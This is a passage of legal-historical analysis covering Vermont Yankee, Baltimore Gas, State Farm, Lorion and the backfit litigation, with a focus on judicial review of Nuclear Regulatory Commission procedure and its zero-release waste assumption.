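NRDC argued that section 553 set only a minimum, and that courts could require more procedure when a rule was technically complex or very important. A 1945 Senate report gave this argument some support. It described the section as stating "minimum requirements" and said that matters of great import should "naturally be accorded more elaborate public procedures". Rehnquist read the same passage as leaving the choice of further procedures to the agency. This is the more natural reading, since the report refers to considerations that would govern "the agency's determination" of how far its proceedings should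 go. He also rejected the argument that NEPA allowed courts to require more, because the statute imposes only the procedures in its own text.

Rehnquist then described three kinds of harm that court-made procedure would do. If judges could decide afterwards whether an agency had used the best procedures, nobody could predict the result, and agencies would protect themselves by holding something close to a trial for every rule. He cited a 1974 article by Judge Wright that made this prediction. There was already some evidence against it. Stephen Williams, then a law professor and later the judge who wrote *Allied-Signal*, had studied cases in which courts ordered agencies to allow cross-examination. According to Bazelon's account of the study, the parties usually agreed on something simpler, such as a written explanation of the agency's methods or a meeting with its staff, and agencies had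 not generally retreated into trials. Tamm, however, concluded from the same study that opponents valued the right to cross-examine mainly for the delay and bargaining power it gave them.

Rehnquist's second objection was that the lower court had judged the AEC's procedures by the record they eventually produced, although the AEC had to choose them beforehand. He called this "Monday morning quarterbacking". The objection is good in general but weaker on these facts, because the opponents' lawyer had begun his remarks to the hearing board by asking for a chance to question Pittman's assurances. The record was still open then, and the AEC did not issue the rule for more than a year.

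Rehnquist's last objection, which he thought perhaps the most important, was that Bazelon had wrongly assumed that more procedure makes a better record. An agency can base an informal rule on studies, comments and its own files, and it need not hold a hearing. For example, a properly referenced report on the warehouse, which is roughly what Tamm had proposed, would have filled most of the gaps in Pittman's statement without cross-examination.

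The exceptions are narrow. Courts must still enforce any procedure that a statute requires. The Constitution may require more when a decision affects a very small number of people, each for individual reasons. Rehnquist left open whether a court could step in if an agency made a "totally unjustified departure" from long-settled practice. NRDC cited three earlier AEC rulemakings that had supposedly allowed cross-examination, but he considered them unusual because many others had not. He also allowed for "extremely compelling circumstances" without giving an example. Danger and technical difficulty evidently do not qualify on their own, since the Court found no such circumstances in a case about waste that stays toxic for a quarter of a million years.

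The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the evidence supported Table S-3 back for ordinary review under the APA, and Rehnquist cited *Chenery* to make clear that the contemporaneous-reasons rule applied. Bazelon and his colleagues were free to adopt Tamm's view and strike down the table again. Some environmental groups therefore described the result as close to a victory, which the Environmental Law Reporter thought too optimistic. The appeals court later struck down the table, including its assumption that buried waste would never escape. The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court a second time (McChesney, 1983, *Vermont Yankee Revisited*).

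The plant was never at much risk of losing its license. In 1977 the commission had applied an interim version of the table to Vermont Yankee and found that the benefits still outweighed the costs.

### Midland: what objectors must do

The companion case concerned two reactors that Consumers Power Company planned to build at Midland, Michigan, partly to supply steam to a Dow Chemical plant across the river. A coalition called Saginaw, led by a local study group, submitted 119 environmental contentions, 17 of them about energy conservation. The AEC's environmental statement compared the reactors with other ways of generating electricity but not with reducing electricity use. The licensing board said it was not its place to decide whether Americans' customary uses of electricity were "proper". Saginaw did not attend the environmental hearings in May and June 1972.

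In November 1973 the AEC ruled in another case that boards should consider some energy conservation questions, and Saginaw asked it to reopen Midland. The AEC refused, saying that objectors had to make specific proposals in good time, with some showing that these were reasonably available and would together reduce demand enough to make the plant unnecessary.

Bazelon's court decided *Nelson Aeschliman v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* on the same day as the waste case. Bazelon held that the AEC had put too much of the work on the objectors. NEPA makes the agency responsible for studying alternatives, as Wright had held in *Calvert Cliffs*. Once Saginaw had drawn attention to a plausible alternative, the AEC had to make a preliminary inquiry and, if it went no further, explain why, though a short explanation would often be enough.

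Rehnquist found this reasoning "not entirely unappealing" in the abstract but wrong for Midland. He wrote that an agency cannot study every conceivable alternative, so the term "alternatives" must be limited by feasibility. He judged the AEC by what it knew in 1972, before the oil shortage of 1973 made conservation a serious subject in most of government. People who want an agency to explore a new idea, he wrote, must take part in a way that "alerts the agency to the intervenors' position and contentions". They cannot mention it obscurely, offer nothing further, and then ask a court to overturn the decision because the agency overlooked it. The AEC had not demanded full proof, only enough "to require reasonable minds to inquire further".

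Some facts were less favourable to the AEC than this suggests. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, AEC witnesses had told Congress as early as two years before the Midland statement that the agency recognised a duty to consider conservation. Rehnquist wrote that Saginaw had "virtually declined to participate", but the group had submitted 119 contentions. He also quoted its remark that it had "no conventional findings of fact to set forth", while Bazelon recorded that it did submit proposed findings. Both statements may be true if the findings were unconventional.

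The Environmental Law Reporter appears to have misread a passage in Rehnquist's opinion as confirming that an agency must investigate an alternative once comments draw enough attention to it. Rehnquist was summarising Bazelon's view there, and he rejected it in the next paragraph. After Midland, an objector who wants to rely on an alternative in court must have described it to the agency specifically, on time, and with some reason to believe it would work.

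### The advisory committee's letter

The other dispute at Midland was about a five-page letter from 1970, in which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported favourably on the design. The committee discussed about half a dozen problems and then mentioned, without naming them, "other problems" that it had identified in earlier reports on large reactors. It believed that the builders could solve these during construction. Saginaw sent the committee 337 written questions, along with demands for documents, to find out what the other problems were, but the licensing board refused all the questions and demands.

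Bazelon agreed that committee members did not have to answer questions about how they had reached their views, but he held that the letter did not satisfy the statute. In 1957, Congress had required the committee to publish its reports, after the AEC gave Fermi 1 a construction permit despite an unpublished adverse report. A report that left an ordinary reader unable to tell what hazards remained defeated the purpose of publication. Bazelon wanted a short explanation that a layman could follow, with references to the earlier reports. The NRC complied at first, and in October 1976 its licensing board sent the letter back to the committee for clarification.

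Rehnquist thought that the committee's main job was to give technical advice and that informing the public was secondary. The earlier reports were on file in the commission's public reading room. He wrote that undoing seven years of review because one report referred to problems discussed in others "borders on the Kafkaesque", and he repeated the company's description of the ruling as "judicial intervention run riot".

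Rehnquist had good grounds for saying that no statute allowed a court to order the committee to write for laymen. His claim that no member of the public had asked for the report to be sent back is less persuasive. It may be true, but Saginaw had asked what the other problems were, and the reading room was of limited use to someone who did not know which reports to ask for. He ended by saying that Congress had decided "to at least try nuclear energy", and that judges should not reopen that decision while claiming to review an agency's work.

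### The early debate

Much of the first academic response was hostile. Richard Stewart, writing in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978, defended the D.C. Circuit's approach. Agencies now settled far larger questions by rule than Congress had expected in 1946, and he thought courts had sensibly adapted the APA by requiring a fuller exchange of evidence and argument, much of it on paper. Clark Byse replied in the same issue that even if the extra procedures were useful, the APA had not given judges the power to add them.

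Kenneth Culp Davis, the author of a leading treatise on administrative law, went further than Stewart. In a 1980 article he called *Vermont Yankee* a rare case of a unanimous Supreme Court speaking with little or no authority. Judges had always developed administrative law case by case, and section 559 of the APA preserves additional requirements "otherwise recognized by law". Rehnquist had not discussed that phrase, and Davis was right to call the omission a gap. But if the phrase lets courts add requirements whenever they think it wise, section 553 settles very little, and it is hard to see why Congress spent years negotiating it.

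Antonin Scalia, then a law professor in Chicago, agreed that the D.C. Circuit had overstepped. He suggested that it had acted as if it were in charge of administrative law because the Supreme Court so rarely took notice. But he doubted Rehnquist's view of the APA as a settled bargain. Agencies made few major rules in 1946, and courts did not then examine a detailed record for each one. Because both had changed, he thought Congress should write new procedures suited to different kinds of rule. He therefore disagreed with Davis and Stewart about who should decide, but accepted much of their argument that the 1946 procedures were no longer good enough.

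Stephen Breyer, then at Harvard and later a Supreme Court justice, was more interested in the effect on energy. In the 1970s, a utility that could not build a reactor would often have burned coal instead, and mining and burning coal killed people every year. A court hearing a challenge to a nuclear licence considers only the nuclear risk. Each time it sends the licence back, it delays nuclear power and makes it more expensive, but does nothing about the coal plant that may take its place. Judges who review nuclear power strictly could therefore push the country towards the more harmful fuel, however careful they are in each case. Breyer saw this as a reason for courts to show restraint on the substance of nuclear decisions as well as the procedure.

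Later estimates support Breyer's ranking of the two fuels. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Markandya and Wilkinson put coal in Europe at roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power at less than 0.1. But his argument also depends on what replaces the reactor. If lower demand makes up for the lost power, as Saginaw had wanted the AEC to consider, no extra coal is burned and the comparison doesn't apply. The commission can also include the harm from coal in its environmental study, where a court will see it. Breyer's argument is stronger against shutting down a plant for years than against asking the commission to document its claims about waste. The commission could have done that while Vermont Yankee kept running.

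### Reasons and data in place of hearings

Courts soon found they could get much of what they wanted without ordering any procedure. The justices had sent Table S-3 back for review of the record, confirming that a rule must have adequate support and explanation. In practice an agency can show this only by collecting evidence, publishing it and answering the serious criticisms in writing, a process lawyers call a paper hearing.

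The two main demands came from *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit case about cement plants. An agency had to respond to significant comments, and it had to disclose the data behind its proposal in time for people to criticise them. Oddly, Rehnquist quoted *Portland Cement* with approval in the Midland half of his opinion, for the point that an agency's silence about a comment matters only if the comment is important enough, which assumes that silence about an important comment does matter.

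The D.C. Circuit applied the disclosure rule to the commission itself in 1982, in *Connecticut Light and Power v. NRC*, when utilities challenged new fire-protection requirements. Judge Mikva wrote that an agency must make its technical studies available for comment rather than play "hunt the peanut" with them. He criticised the commission but upheld the requirements because the industry had seen enough of the technical background.

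Whether a court evades *Vermont Yankee* depends on what it demands. Demanding reasons does not evade the ruling, because section 706 requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions, and they cannot do so without an explanation to examine. The Supreme Court took a similar position in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990). It accepted that the APA requires an agency to take whatever steps it needs to explain its decision to a reviewing court, but it would not let the lower court specify those steps.

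Disclosure of data is harder to defend. Publishing studies and waiting for comments is an extra step for the agency, and section 553 requires notice only of the proposed rule's terms or substance, or of the subjects involved. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, made this objection in 2008 in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC*, where his colleagues ordered the Federal Communications Commission to release blacked-out parts of staff studies. He thought *Portland Cement* could not be reconciled with the text of the APA or with *Vermont Yankee*. The usual answer is that section 553 also guarantees an opportunity to participate, and people cannot say much about a study they have not seen. That seems right for a study on which the whole rule depends, such as the Environmental Survey, but it becomes less convincing as courts extend it to every document an agency has consulted.

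In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court restated the bar on court-made procedure without settling this dispute. The Department of Labor had reversed its position on whether mortgage loan officers qualified for overtime pay. It announced the change in an interpretive rule, which states what existing law means and is exempt from notice and comment under the APA. The D.C. Circuit had held since 1997 that an agency must still take comments before reversing a settled interpretation. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the Court, rejected this as the kind of judge-made requirement that *Vermont Yankee* forbids, and Davis's reading of section 559 did not prevail.

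Sotomayor added that an agency may have to explain a change of position more fully, particularly if people have relied on the old position or the new one contradicts the agency's earlier findings. She also stated as settled law that an agency that takes comments must respond to the significant ones, although section 553 requires it only to consider them. If those rules and *Portland Cement* had governed the AEC in 1973, NRDC would still have had no right to question Pittman, but the AEC would have had to publish his evidence before people commented, produce any studies it was based on, and answer the objections about Lyons and the next thousand years.

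## 1979 to 1983: Baltimore Gas, State Farm and deference to risk judgments

The commission was already strengthening the thin record behind Table S-3 while the Supreme Court was considering *Vermont Yankee*. It put an interim version of the table into force in March 1977 and adopted the final one in 1979. According to the NRC, the board that reviewed the staff's work took guidance from Bazelon's 1976 opinion, which had asked for predictions based on existing technology and on developments that could be extrapolated from it. The D.C. Circuit struck down the table again in 1982, and the Supreme Court again reversed in *Baltimore Gas* in June 1983.

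### What the table listed

The regulation that contains the table is still in force. Its yearly figures for the model reactor, as given in the NRC's *Uranium fuel cycle environmental data*, include these:

| Effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Land occupied temporarily | 100 acres |
| Land occupied permanently | 13 acres |
| Water discharged | 11,377 million gallons |
| Sulphur oxides released | 4,400 tonnes |
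| Krypton-85 gas released | 400,000 curies |
| Tritium gas released | 18,100 curies |
| Low-level waste in shallow burial | 11,300 curies |
| High-level and transuranic waste in deep burial | 11 million curies |

A curie is a unit of radioactivity, and transuranic waste contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. Some entries compare the effects with those of a coal plant. The entry for radon gas has no number, only a note that the commission is reconsidering it. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1982) reprints the table with the same note.

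The litigation was about the last row of the table, where the only words beside the 11 million curies are "Buried at Federal Repository". The table gives no figure for leaking radioactivity because the commission assumed that none would leak once the repository was sealed. This became known as the zero-release assumption. No such repository existed, and the commission had not chosen a site for one.

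The commission based its assumption on a chamber several hundred metres down in bedded salt. In a technical paper on waste disposal, Claiborne called the early concept "simple and seemingly adequate". Groundwater had not circulated at the possible sites for a very long time, so it hardly seemed to matter whether the waste canisters corroded. Salt also flows slowly under pressure and tends to close cracks. But in 1975 the government had widened its search to hard rocks, which were less favourable because groundwater might fill a repository soon after it closed.

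The commission acknowledged the weak points in the statement it published with the final rule, which O'Connor (1983) summarised in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. Water might get in through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. The commission thought this unlikely, and found the evidence that a suitable site would be found "tentative but favorable". It decided not to write the uncertainty into the table or to let licensing boards weigh it. The boards dealt with the fuel cycle "only peripherally", it explained, and it saw no advantage in having them reconsider the same question for each reactor. It concluded that, for this limited purpose, it was reasonable to use the assumption which "the probabilities favor".

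David Strauss, the government's lawyer, gave the justices some of the staff's risk estimates, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument (1983). A meteorite a mile and a quarter wide would contaminate the land for about eleven miles around, but one would be expected to hit the repository only once in ten trillion years. A new earthquake fault would cut through a typical site once in 25 billion years. Groundwater was the likelier problem, but it moves so slowly that the staff calculated the most exposed person would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation. That would about double the person's normal exposure, a small but nonzero effect.

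At a licensing hearing, an opponent could still use the rest of the table to argue, for example, that 400,000 curies of krypton would damage people's health, because the final rule left health effects open. But the opponent could not argue that the repository might leak, as Strauss confirmed when the justices pressed him.

### The 1982 appeals ruling

The case was argued in September 1980, and the D.C. Circuit decided it on 27 April 1982. Bazelon wrote for the majority. He could not tell whether the commission meant its zero-release assumption as a fact or as a way of dividing up work, so he considered both.

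If it was a finding of fact, he thought it plainly wrong. The commission had agreed with doubts raised in scientific studies about whether a permanent repository could be developed and would perform as expected, so it could not also find that there was no risk.

Bazelon did not object to the commission taking the waste question from its boards and answering it centrally. He accepted that it could even have worked out one figure for the costs and benefits common to all reactors and told the boards to use it. But in his view NEPA required the cost to be considered somewhere in the decision, and it never was. The commission had not found the uncertainties insignificant or outweighed by other benefits, and the boards could not consider them. He named two costs that were left out: the harm from a faulty repository, and the risk of having to keep waste at the reactors until a repository opened.

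Judge Edwards, visiting from the Sixth Circuit, agreed about the waste. In a separate opinion, he also worried that the commission's proposed explanation of the table avoided discussing plutonium, although the commission had kept open the option of using plutonium as reactor fuel. He feared that the commission would treat a court's approval of the table as settling the matter.

Judge Wilkey wrote a 65-page dissent, by the NRC's count. He accused the majority of casting the court as "high public protector of all that is good" against the evils of the nuclear age, and of reviving under a new heading an approach that the Supreme Court had unanimously rejected in 1978. In his view, the commission had examined the uncertainties, published them and reasonably concluded that safe burial was likely, and a court could require nothing more. McChesney noted that the ruling cast doubt on some ninety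 permits and licences that the commission had issued since 1974.

Bazelon's second argument is better than Wilkey allowed. Waste can be a reason to refuse one reactor and license another, even though every reactor of a given size produces about the same amount. Suppose the risk of a leak adds $10 million to the cost of each plant. That would not change the decision on a plant whose benefits exceed its other costs by $500 million, but it would justify refusing one whose margin is only $5 million. If the commission believed the risk was worth far less than any plant's margin, it had to say so.

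### Three grounds for upholding the rule

The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none, with Justice Powell not taking part. Still, O'Connor agreed with Bazelon, as a general proposition, that an agency must let all significant environmental risks count in deciding whether to go ahead. The commission could leave the uncertainty out of individual cases only if it had reasonably decided, for all plants together, that the uncertainty was too small to change the decision in any case.

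O'Connor took the commission to have found that the less likely outcome could never change the decision in a case. The passage she quoted from the 1979 statement is less clear. In it, the commission wrote that boards would gain nothing by weighing the uncertainties again, and that it was reasonable to assume the likelier outcome. Neither is quite the same as that finding. She may have read the statement as a whole correctly, but the contemporaneous-reasons rule required the finding to be the commission's own, and she generously supplied wording that the quoted passage lacks.

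She then gave three reasons for thinking the assumption reasonable, beginning with its limited purpose. The commission was filling in one line of a table for use in reactor licensing, while it and other agencies were choosing a site and a disposal method in separate programmes. It had also begun a "waste confidence" proceeding to examine whether the waste could be disposed of safely, and Strauss told the Court that the commission would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence that safe disposal was possible.

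The rule would probably have failed without this ground. If the commission had used the same assumption of zero releases to license a repository, it would have assumed what it had to decide. The separate waste confidence proceeding mattered for the same reason, since the commission could consider there the question it had kept from its licensing boards. But the rule's purpose was limited only in a technical sense. Its table applied to every new light-water reactor, the standard American type, and the waste confidence proceeding was still unfinished when O'Connor relied on it.

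Commissioner Gilinsky had made a similar complaint in 1979. He thought the commission should address directly whether to license any reactors given the waste problem, rather than hide its answer in a table of numbers. But he also called it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would change the result for a particular plant, and he looked to the waste confidence proceeding for a proper answer. O'Connor used his view to support the rule. It supports her on individual licences, but it rests on his estimate of how wide the margins were, and she cited no calculation of them.

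O'Connor's next reason was that the commission had deliberately overstated other effects. It assumed that the canisters and the metal cladding around the fuel would corrode before the repository was sealed, and that all the radioactive gas would escape during the six to twenty years the repository was open. She held that the commission could balance an overestimate of early releases against an underestimate of later ones. Commissioner Bradford had accepted the zero-release assumption for much the same reason.

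This argument is weaker than it looks because the two errors concern different substances and different people. Nearly all the gas in the table is krypton-85 and tritium, which lose half their radioactivity in eleven or twelve years. The long-lived gases, carbon-14 and iodine-129, total about 25 curies. If the commission overstated the krypton release, it overstated the dose to people alive in the next few decades. A leaking repository would expose people thousands of years from now to plutonium and similar elements. Someone comparing total harm might offset one error against the other, but only after deciding how much weight to give harm to the later group. The commission did, however, make the offsetting argument itself in 1979, so its lawyers did not add it later.

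The rule would probably have survived without the overstatement. The staff's models had predicted minor consequences from nearly all failures, and the commission could have defended its figure of zero as the best estimate of a small number. Its case would have been weaker, though, because nothing would have offset that optimistic figure.

O'Connor's last reason, the one lawyers remember, was that the commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". When a court reviews that kind of scientific judgment, as opposed to simple findings of fact, it must generally be "at its most deferential". This reason seems to have mattered least to the decision. She recorded that NRDC had not challenged the prediction that a leak-free repository was likely, that the appeals court had not ruled on it, and that nobody seriously disputed it before her. The parties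 disagreed about whether licensing boards should be told of the remaining doubt and allowed to weigh it, which knowledge of salt geology does not settle. At the end of the opinion she described the assumption as "a policy judgment" and upheld it under the ordinary test of whether the commission had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice.

The precedent O'Connor cited also fits awkwardly. In 1980 the Court had struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not first found that existing levels posed a significant risk. The main opinion added that an agency working at the edge of scientific knowledge could use cautious assumptions about cancer and risk protecting people too much rather than too little. The zero-release assumption risked protecting them too little. O'Connor also cited Justice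 Marshall's dissent, which argued for more deferential review. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* records that Marshall would have upheld the benzene limit, so he too was defending an agency's choice of the safer course.

### The weight of disclosure

O'Connor thought the sheer volume of the proceedings impressive, but she put "far greater importance" on the commission having digested the material and disclosed all the substantial risks in its published statement. She found two aims in NEPA, proper consideration and disclosure, so an agency that hid the uncertainty would have broken the statute even if its geology was sound. Disclosure also allowed the Court to rely on the other grounds, because the commission had said at the time that the purpose was limited and the overstatement deliberate.

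During the argument, O'Connor asked NRDC's lawyer, Timothy Atkeson, whether the commission had considered the relevant evidence, and he answered that on the whole it had. She then asked whether it had adequately described the environmental questions about waste, and he replied that it had identified "all the major areas of uncertainty". His complaint was that the commission had acknowledged each uncertainty but left them all out of the table. After those answers, he had little chance of persuading the Court that the commission had ignored anything.

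Justice Stevens pressed the government harder on disclosure than anyone else. He asked Strauss where a reader of a plant's environmental impact statement would find the uncertainty about waste. Strauss said it was in Table S-3 and the documents the table referred to. Stevens said Strauss's explanation was "a lot plainer to the ordinary layman" than the table. Strauss doubted that a summary could add anything to what he had just told the Court.

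Strauss had a better argument for keeping the question away from the boards. The commission had made one prominent decision that the public could find and criticise. If each board weighed the doubts for itself, their scattered judgments would be obscure and hard to compare. This is a persuasive reason for deciding centrally, but it does not explain why a plant's impact statement could not have included a paragraph about the risk, and Strauss admitted that he knew of no rule against it. O'Connor was satisfied with the published statement and the cross-references to the staff reports. The seven other justices who took part, including Stevens, joined her opinion.

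The first version of the table is harder to defend on this basis. In 1974 the record on waste consisted largely of Pittman's statement, which even Judge Tamm had found inadequate. O'Connor reversed the judgment against all three versions, but in the body of her opinion she defended the assumption with the 1979 statement and the later staff studies. She did not separately consider whether the 1974 documents were enough.

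Bazelon had also faulted the first two versions because licensing boards might have read them as forbidding any discussion of health effects. O'Connor agreed that NEPA requires an agency to disclose significant health effects, but nobody had shown her a case of a board refusing such evidence. She repeated the point from the Midland half of *Vermont Yankee* that objectors must raise their concerns clearly with the agency, and she declined to unsettle years of licences over "a minor ambiguity".

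### State Farm, eighteen days later

On 24 June 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court this time ruled against the agency. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered car makers to fit passive restraints, either airbags or seat belts that close automatically. It expected them to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The makers then planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, mostly of a type that drivers could easily detach. In 1981, after a change of president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement. It reasoned that many people would detach the belts and leave them off, so it could no longer be sure that the requirement would bring much benefit for its cost of about a billion dollars.

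Justice White's opinion contains the most widely used statement of the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. An agency's rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. explained its decision in a way that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
4. reached a result so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

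The justices unanimously held that the highway agency had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If drivers would detach automatic belts, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, and the agency had not written one sentence about that. The car makers invoked *Vermont Yankee*, arguing that a court could not force an agency to examine particular alternatives. White replied that they were treating the case as a talisman. Airbags were one of the two technologies that the agency's own rule had allowed, not an idea that a judge had thought up afterwards.

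The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays connected unless the driver disconnects it, while an ordinary belt has to be put on each time, so White thought laziness might lead more people to wear belts if they were automatic. He accepted that agencies must often act without certainty, but said they can't justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". They must explain what the evidence shows and why it leads to their choice.

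The zero-release rule passes most of White's test fairly easily. The commission relied on administrative convenience, which NEPA does not forbid, and its prediction about salt was plausible enough that NRDC did not contest it. Whether its explanation ran counter to the evidence depends on what the zero meant, the question Bazelon raised. O'Connor read it as a working assumption that leaks are unlikely and would do little harm, which the evidence does not contradict, although it does contradict a finding that leaks are impossible.

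The commission risked being found to have ignored an important aspect of the problem. "Buried at Federal Repository" presupposes that someone will build a repository, and Bazelon had pointed out that the waste might have to stay at the reactors if nobody did. The commission could reply that it had discussed the prospects of finding a site and was examining the wider question in another proceeding. That is probably enough to show that it had not "entirely failed" to consider the point, though this depends on the other proceeding eventually producing an answer.

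The two cases can mostly be reconciled by comparing what each agency wrote about the alternative its opponents wanted. NRDC wanted the commission to put the uncertainty in the table or leave it to the boards, and the commission had considered both options in 1979 and explained why it rejected them. The highway agency gave no comparable explanation on airbags. A judge could therefore apply the same test to both agencies, accepting the commission's explanation and faulting the highway agency for giving none.

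*Baltimore Gas* is harder to reconcile with the ruling on automatic belts. Whether drivers will leave a belt fastened is also a prediction within an agency's expertise, yet the majority examined it closely and found the reasoning inadequate. The highway agency was abandoning its own earlier conclusion, and it could have learned more about belt use from cars already on the road, whereas nobody can test a repository for 250,000 years. But these differences explain only part of the change in tone. O'Connor was one of four justices who would have accepted the agency's view of the belts. Justice Rehnquist's partial dissent, which she joined, argued that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the old one. Her positions in the two cases were consistent, because she sided against the highway agency only where it had given no explanation at all. The other five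 justices seem to have been more willing to question a forecast about drivers than one about a salt repository.

### The argument over super-deference

The D.C. Circuit quoted the phrase about the frontiers of science in the Diablo Canyon case in 1984, and another federal appeals court relied on it in 2009 to uphold permits for mountaintop coal mining. Lawyers came to call the approach "super-deference", and litigants were still arguing over it in 2026.

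Some criticism of the decision appeared the same year, in Joel Yellin's 1983 *Yale Law Journal* article "Science, Technology, and Administrative Government." Yellin, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the Table S-3 litigation as his main example. He explained that the reformers of the 1930s had trusted agencies because their staff knew an industry from practical experience. Modern agencies rely instead on mathematical models of things like groundwater or cancer, which outsiders find much harder to check. He argued that special deference to these models upsets the balance between courts and agencies and gives an agency less reason to explain itself.

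His deeper objection was that nobody can fully separate the science in such a decision from the ethics. A regulator has to decide how much proof of safety is enough, and data cannot settle that. For Table S-3, the staff could estimate the dose from a leak scientifically, but deciding whether to enter a small and doubtful dose to distant generations as zero meant deciding how much to care about them. If judges defer to the whole decision as science, the commission never has to defend that choice openly.

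Wendy Wagner argued in 1995 that agencies regularly present policy choices about toxic chemicals as scientific findings, partly because courts review science less strictly. Emily Hammond Meazell attacked super-deference by name in a 2011 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. She thought judges should act as translators, restating an agency's technical reasoning in ordinary language so that the public can follow it and gaps become visible. This is close to Leventhal's view in *Ethyl* that a judge must understand a decision to review it, but it gives the judge a more modest task, because a translator does not have to say whether the agency's reasoning is right.

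Defenders of deference cite the limits of judges that Bazelon and Breyer had already described, and add that a court cannot rerun an agency's model with different assumptions. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, agreed in 1979 that the scientific and political parts of these decisions were inseparable. According to Yellin, he drew the opposite conclusion, that the agency should have full power over questions that mix the two. A judge who overrules the agency on such a question is also making a value choice, with less knowledge and no political accountability. O'Connor relied on the point about accountability when she wrote that Congress, the agencies, the states and the public must settle how far to depend on nuclear power.

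Adrian Vermeule offered another defence in 2015. He argued that when nobody can attach a meaningful probability to an outcome, and more research will not help soon, an agency may have good reason to pick an assumption and proceed, even if it cannot show that its choice is better than the alternatives. A court that demands such a showing is asking for something no agency could provide. This argument fits part of the waste problem well, especially the chance that people in the distant future will dig into a repository. It applies less well to leaks through groundwater, because the commission's staff had been able to model them.

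Yellin thought events had not borne out the 1930s reformers' faith in experts, and he gave the AEC as his example. Committed engineers and scientists had dominated the agency's decisions, which outsiders could not effectively review. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, official inquiries found that reactor regulators had neglected operator training and quality control. These findings are good evidence that experts left to themselves can overlook ordinary problems, but weaker evidence for closer review by judges, because judges had heard nuclear cases for years without catching those failings either.

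McChesney took a position between the two sides. She was troubled that the commission could deal so briefly with doubts about 250,000 years of storage, and asked what, in that case, it could not "sweep under the rug." But NEPA does not say how much weight an agency must give to uncertainty, and she thought Bazelon had come very close to choosing the weight himself. She suggested that Congress might require agencies to discuss uncertainty more fully as the possible harm increases. Under such a rule, the commission could still have entered zero in the table, but it would have had to give the arguments against that figure in each plant's environmental statement.

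## 1984 to 2016: where the commission's reasons failed and where they held

The commission lost several important cases after *Baltimore Gas*, even though courts still said they owed it great deference on technical questions. It usually returned with a fuller explanation for much the same policy, and won. An early dispute in this period, about a reactor in Florida, established what a court should do when the commission's explanation is inadequate.

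### Lorion and the refusal to act

In September 1981 Joette Lorion, writing for a Miami group called the Center for Nuclear Responsibility, asked the commission to suspend the licence of a reactor at Turkey Point, the plant Siegel had feared would be bombed from Cuba. The commission's rules let anyone make such a request. Lorion was worried about worn tubes in the steam generators and about radiation making the steel reactor vessel brittle. A senior official refused her request in a written decision, finding that the problems did not justify a shutdown, and the commissioners let the refusal stand.

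The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1983 that a trial court should review Lorion's case first, because the commission had held no hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one in *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985). O'Connor, who had written *Baltimore Gas*, explained that a court reviewing an agency works from the administrative record, so it has little use for a trial court's power to hear witnesses. If the record does not support the decision, the agency has left out something relevant, or the judges cannot evaluate the decision from the record, the court should normally send the matter back for more investigation or explanation. It should not hold its own inquiry and reach its own answer.

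Under *Chenery*, judges may not uphold a decision for reasons the agency never gave, and under *Lorion* they normally may not replace the agency's answer with their own. Courts that find an explanation inadequate therefore tend to require a new one, and seldom order a reactor to shut.

Lorion's case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the commission's refusal in 1986. The right to review she had won soon narrowed. On 20 March 1985, the day it decided *Lorion*, the Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In that case, prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. O'Connor had left open whether the same rule covered petitions like Lorion's, and by 1989 several appeals courts had held that it did. Today, courts usually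 won't review the commission's reasons for refusing a petition, however weak they are. *Lorion* now matters mainly for what O'Connor wrote about inadequate records, which applies equally to licences and rules.

### Cost and adequate protection

After the Three Mile Island accident, the commission ordered so many changes at existing plants that utilities complained about expensive work of doubtful value. In 1985 it adopted a rule on "backfits", its word for changes it requires at plants it has already licensed. The staff could normally impose a backfit only if it would make the plant substantially safer and the improvement justified the cost. The commission reasoned that this would bring some discipline to its demands.

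The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the commission, argued that the Atomic Energy Act does not let it consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1987. Judge Mikva held that section 182(a) obliges the commission to insist on adequate protection whatever the expense. Another section lets the commission reduce risk beyond that level, and when it does so it may compare costs with benefits. He added that adequate protection did not have to mean zero risk.

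The commission defended its rule as consistent with this reading. Mikva found the wording vague enough to support either side's account and suspected that the commission had made it vague on purpose. The court vacated the whole rule.

The commission issued a new version in 1988 that kept the cost test but exempted any change needed for adequate protection or for compliance with existing requirements. Suppose a new emergency pump costs $50 million. If the plant lacks adequate protection without a new pump, the owner must install one, and cost can matter only in choosing among pumps that are all good enough. If the old pump is adequate and the new one would merely be better, the commission must show that the improvement is worth $50 million.

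The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the commission had never defined adequate protection, so officials could let cost influence the standard without anyone knowing. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. Congress had not defined the term either, and the judges allowed the commission to work out its meaning case by case.

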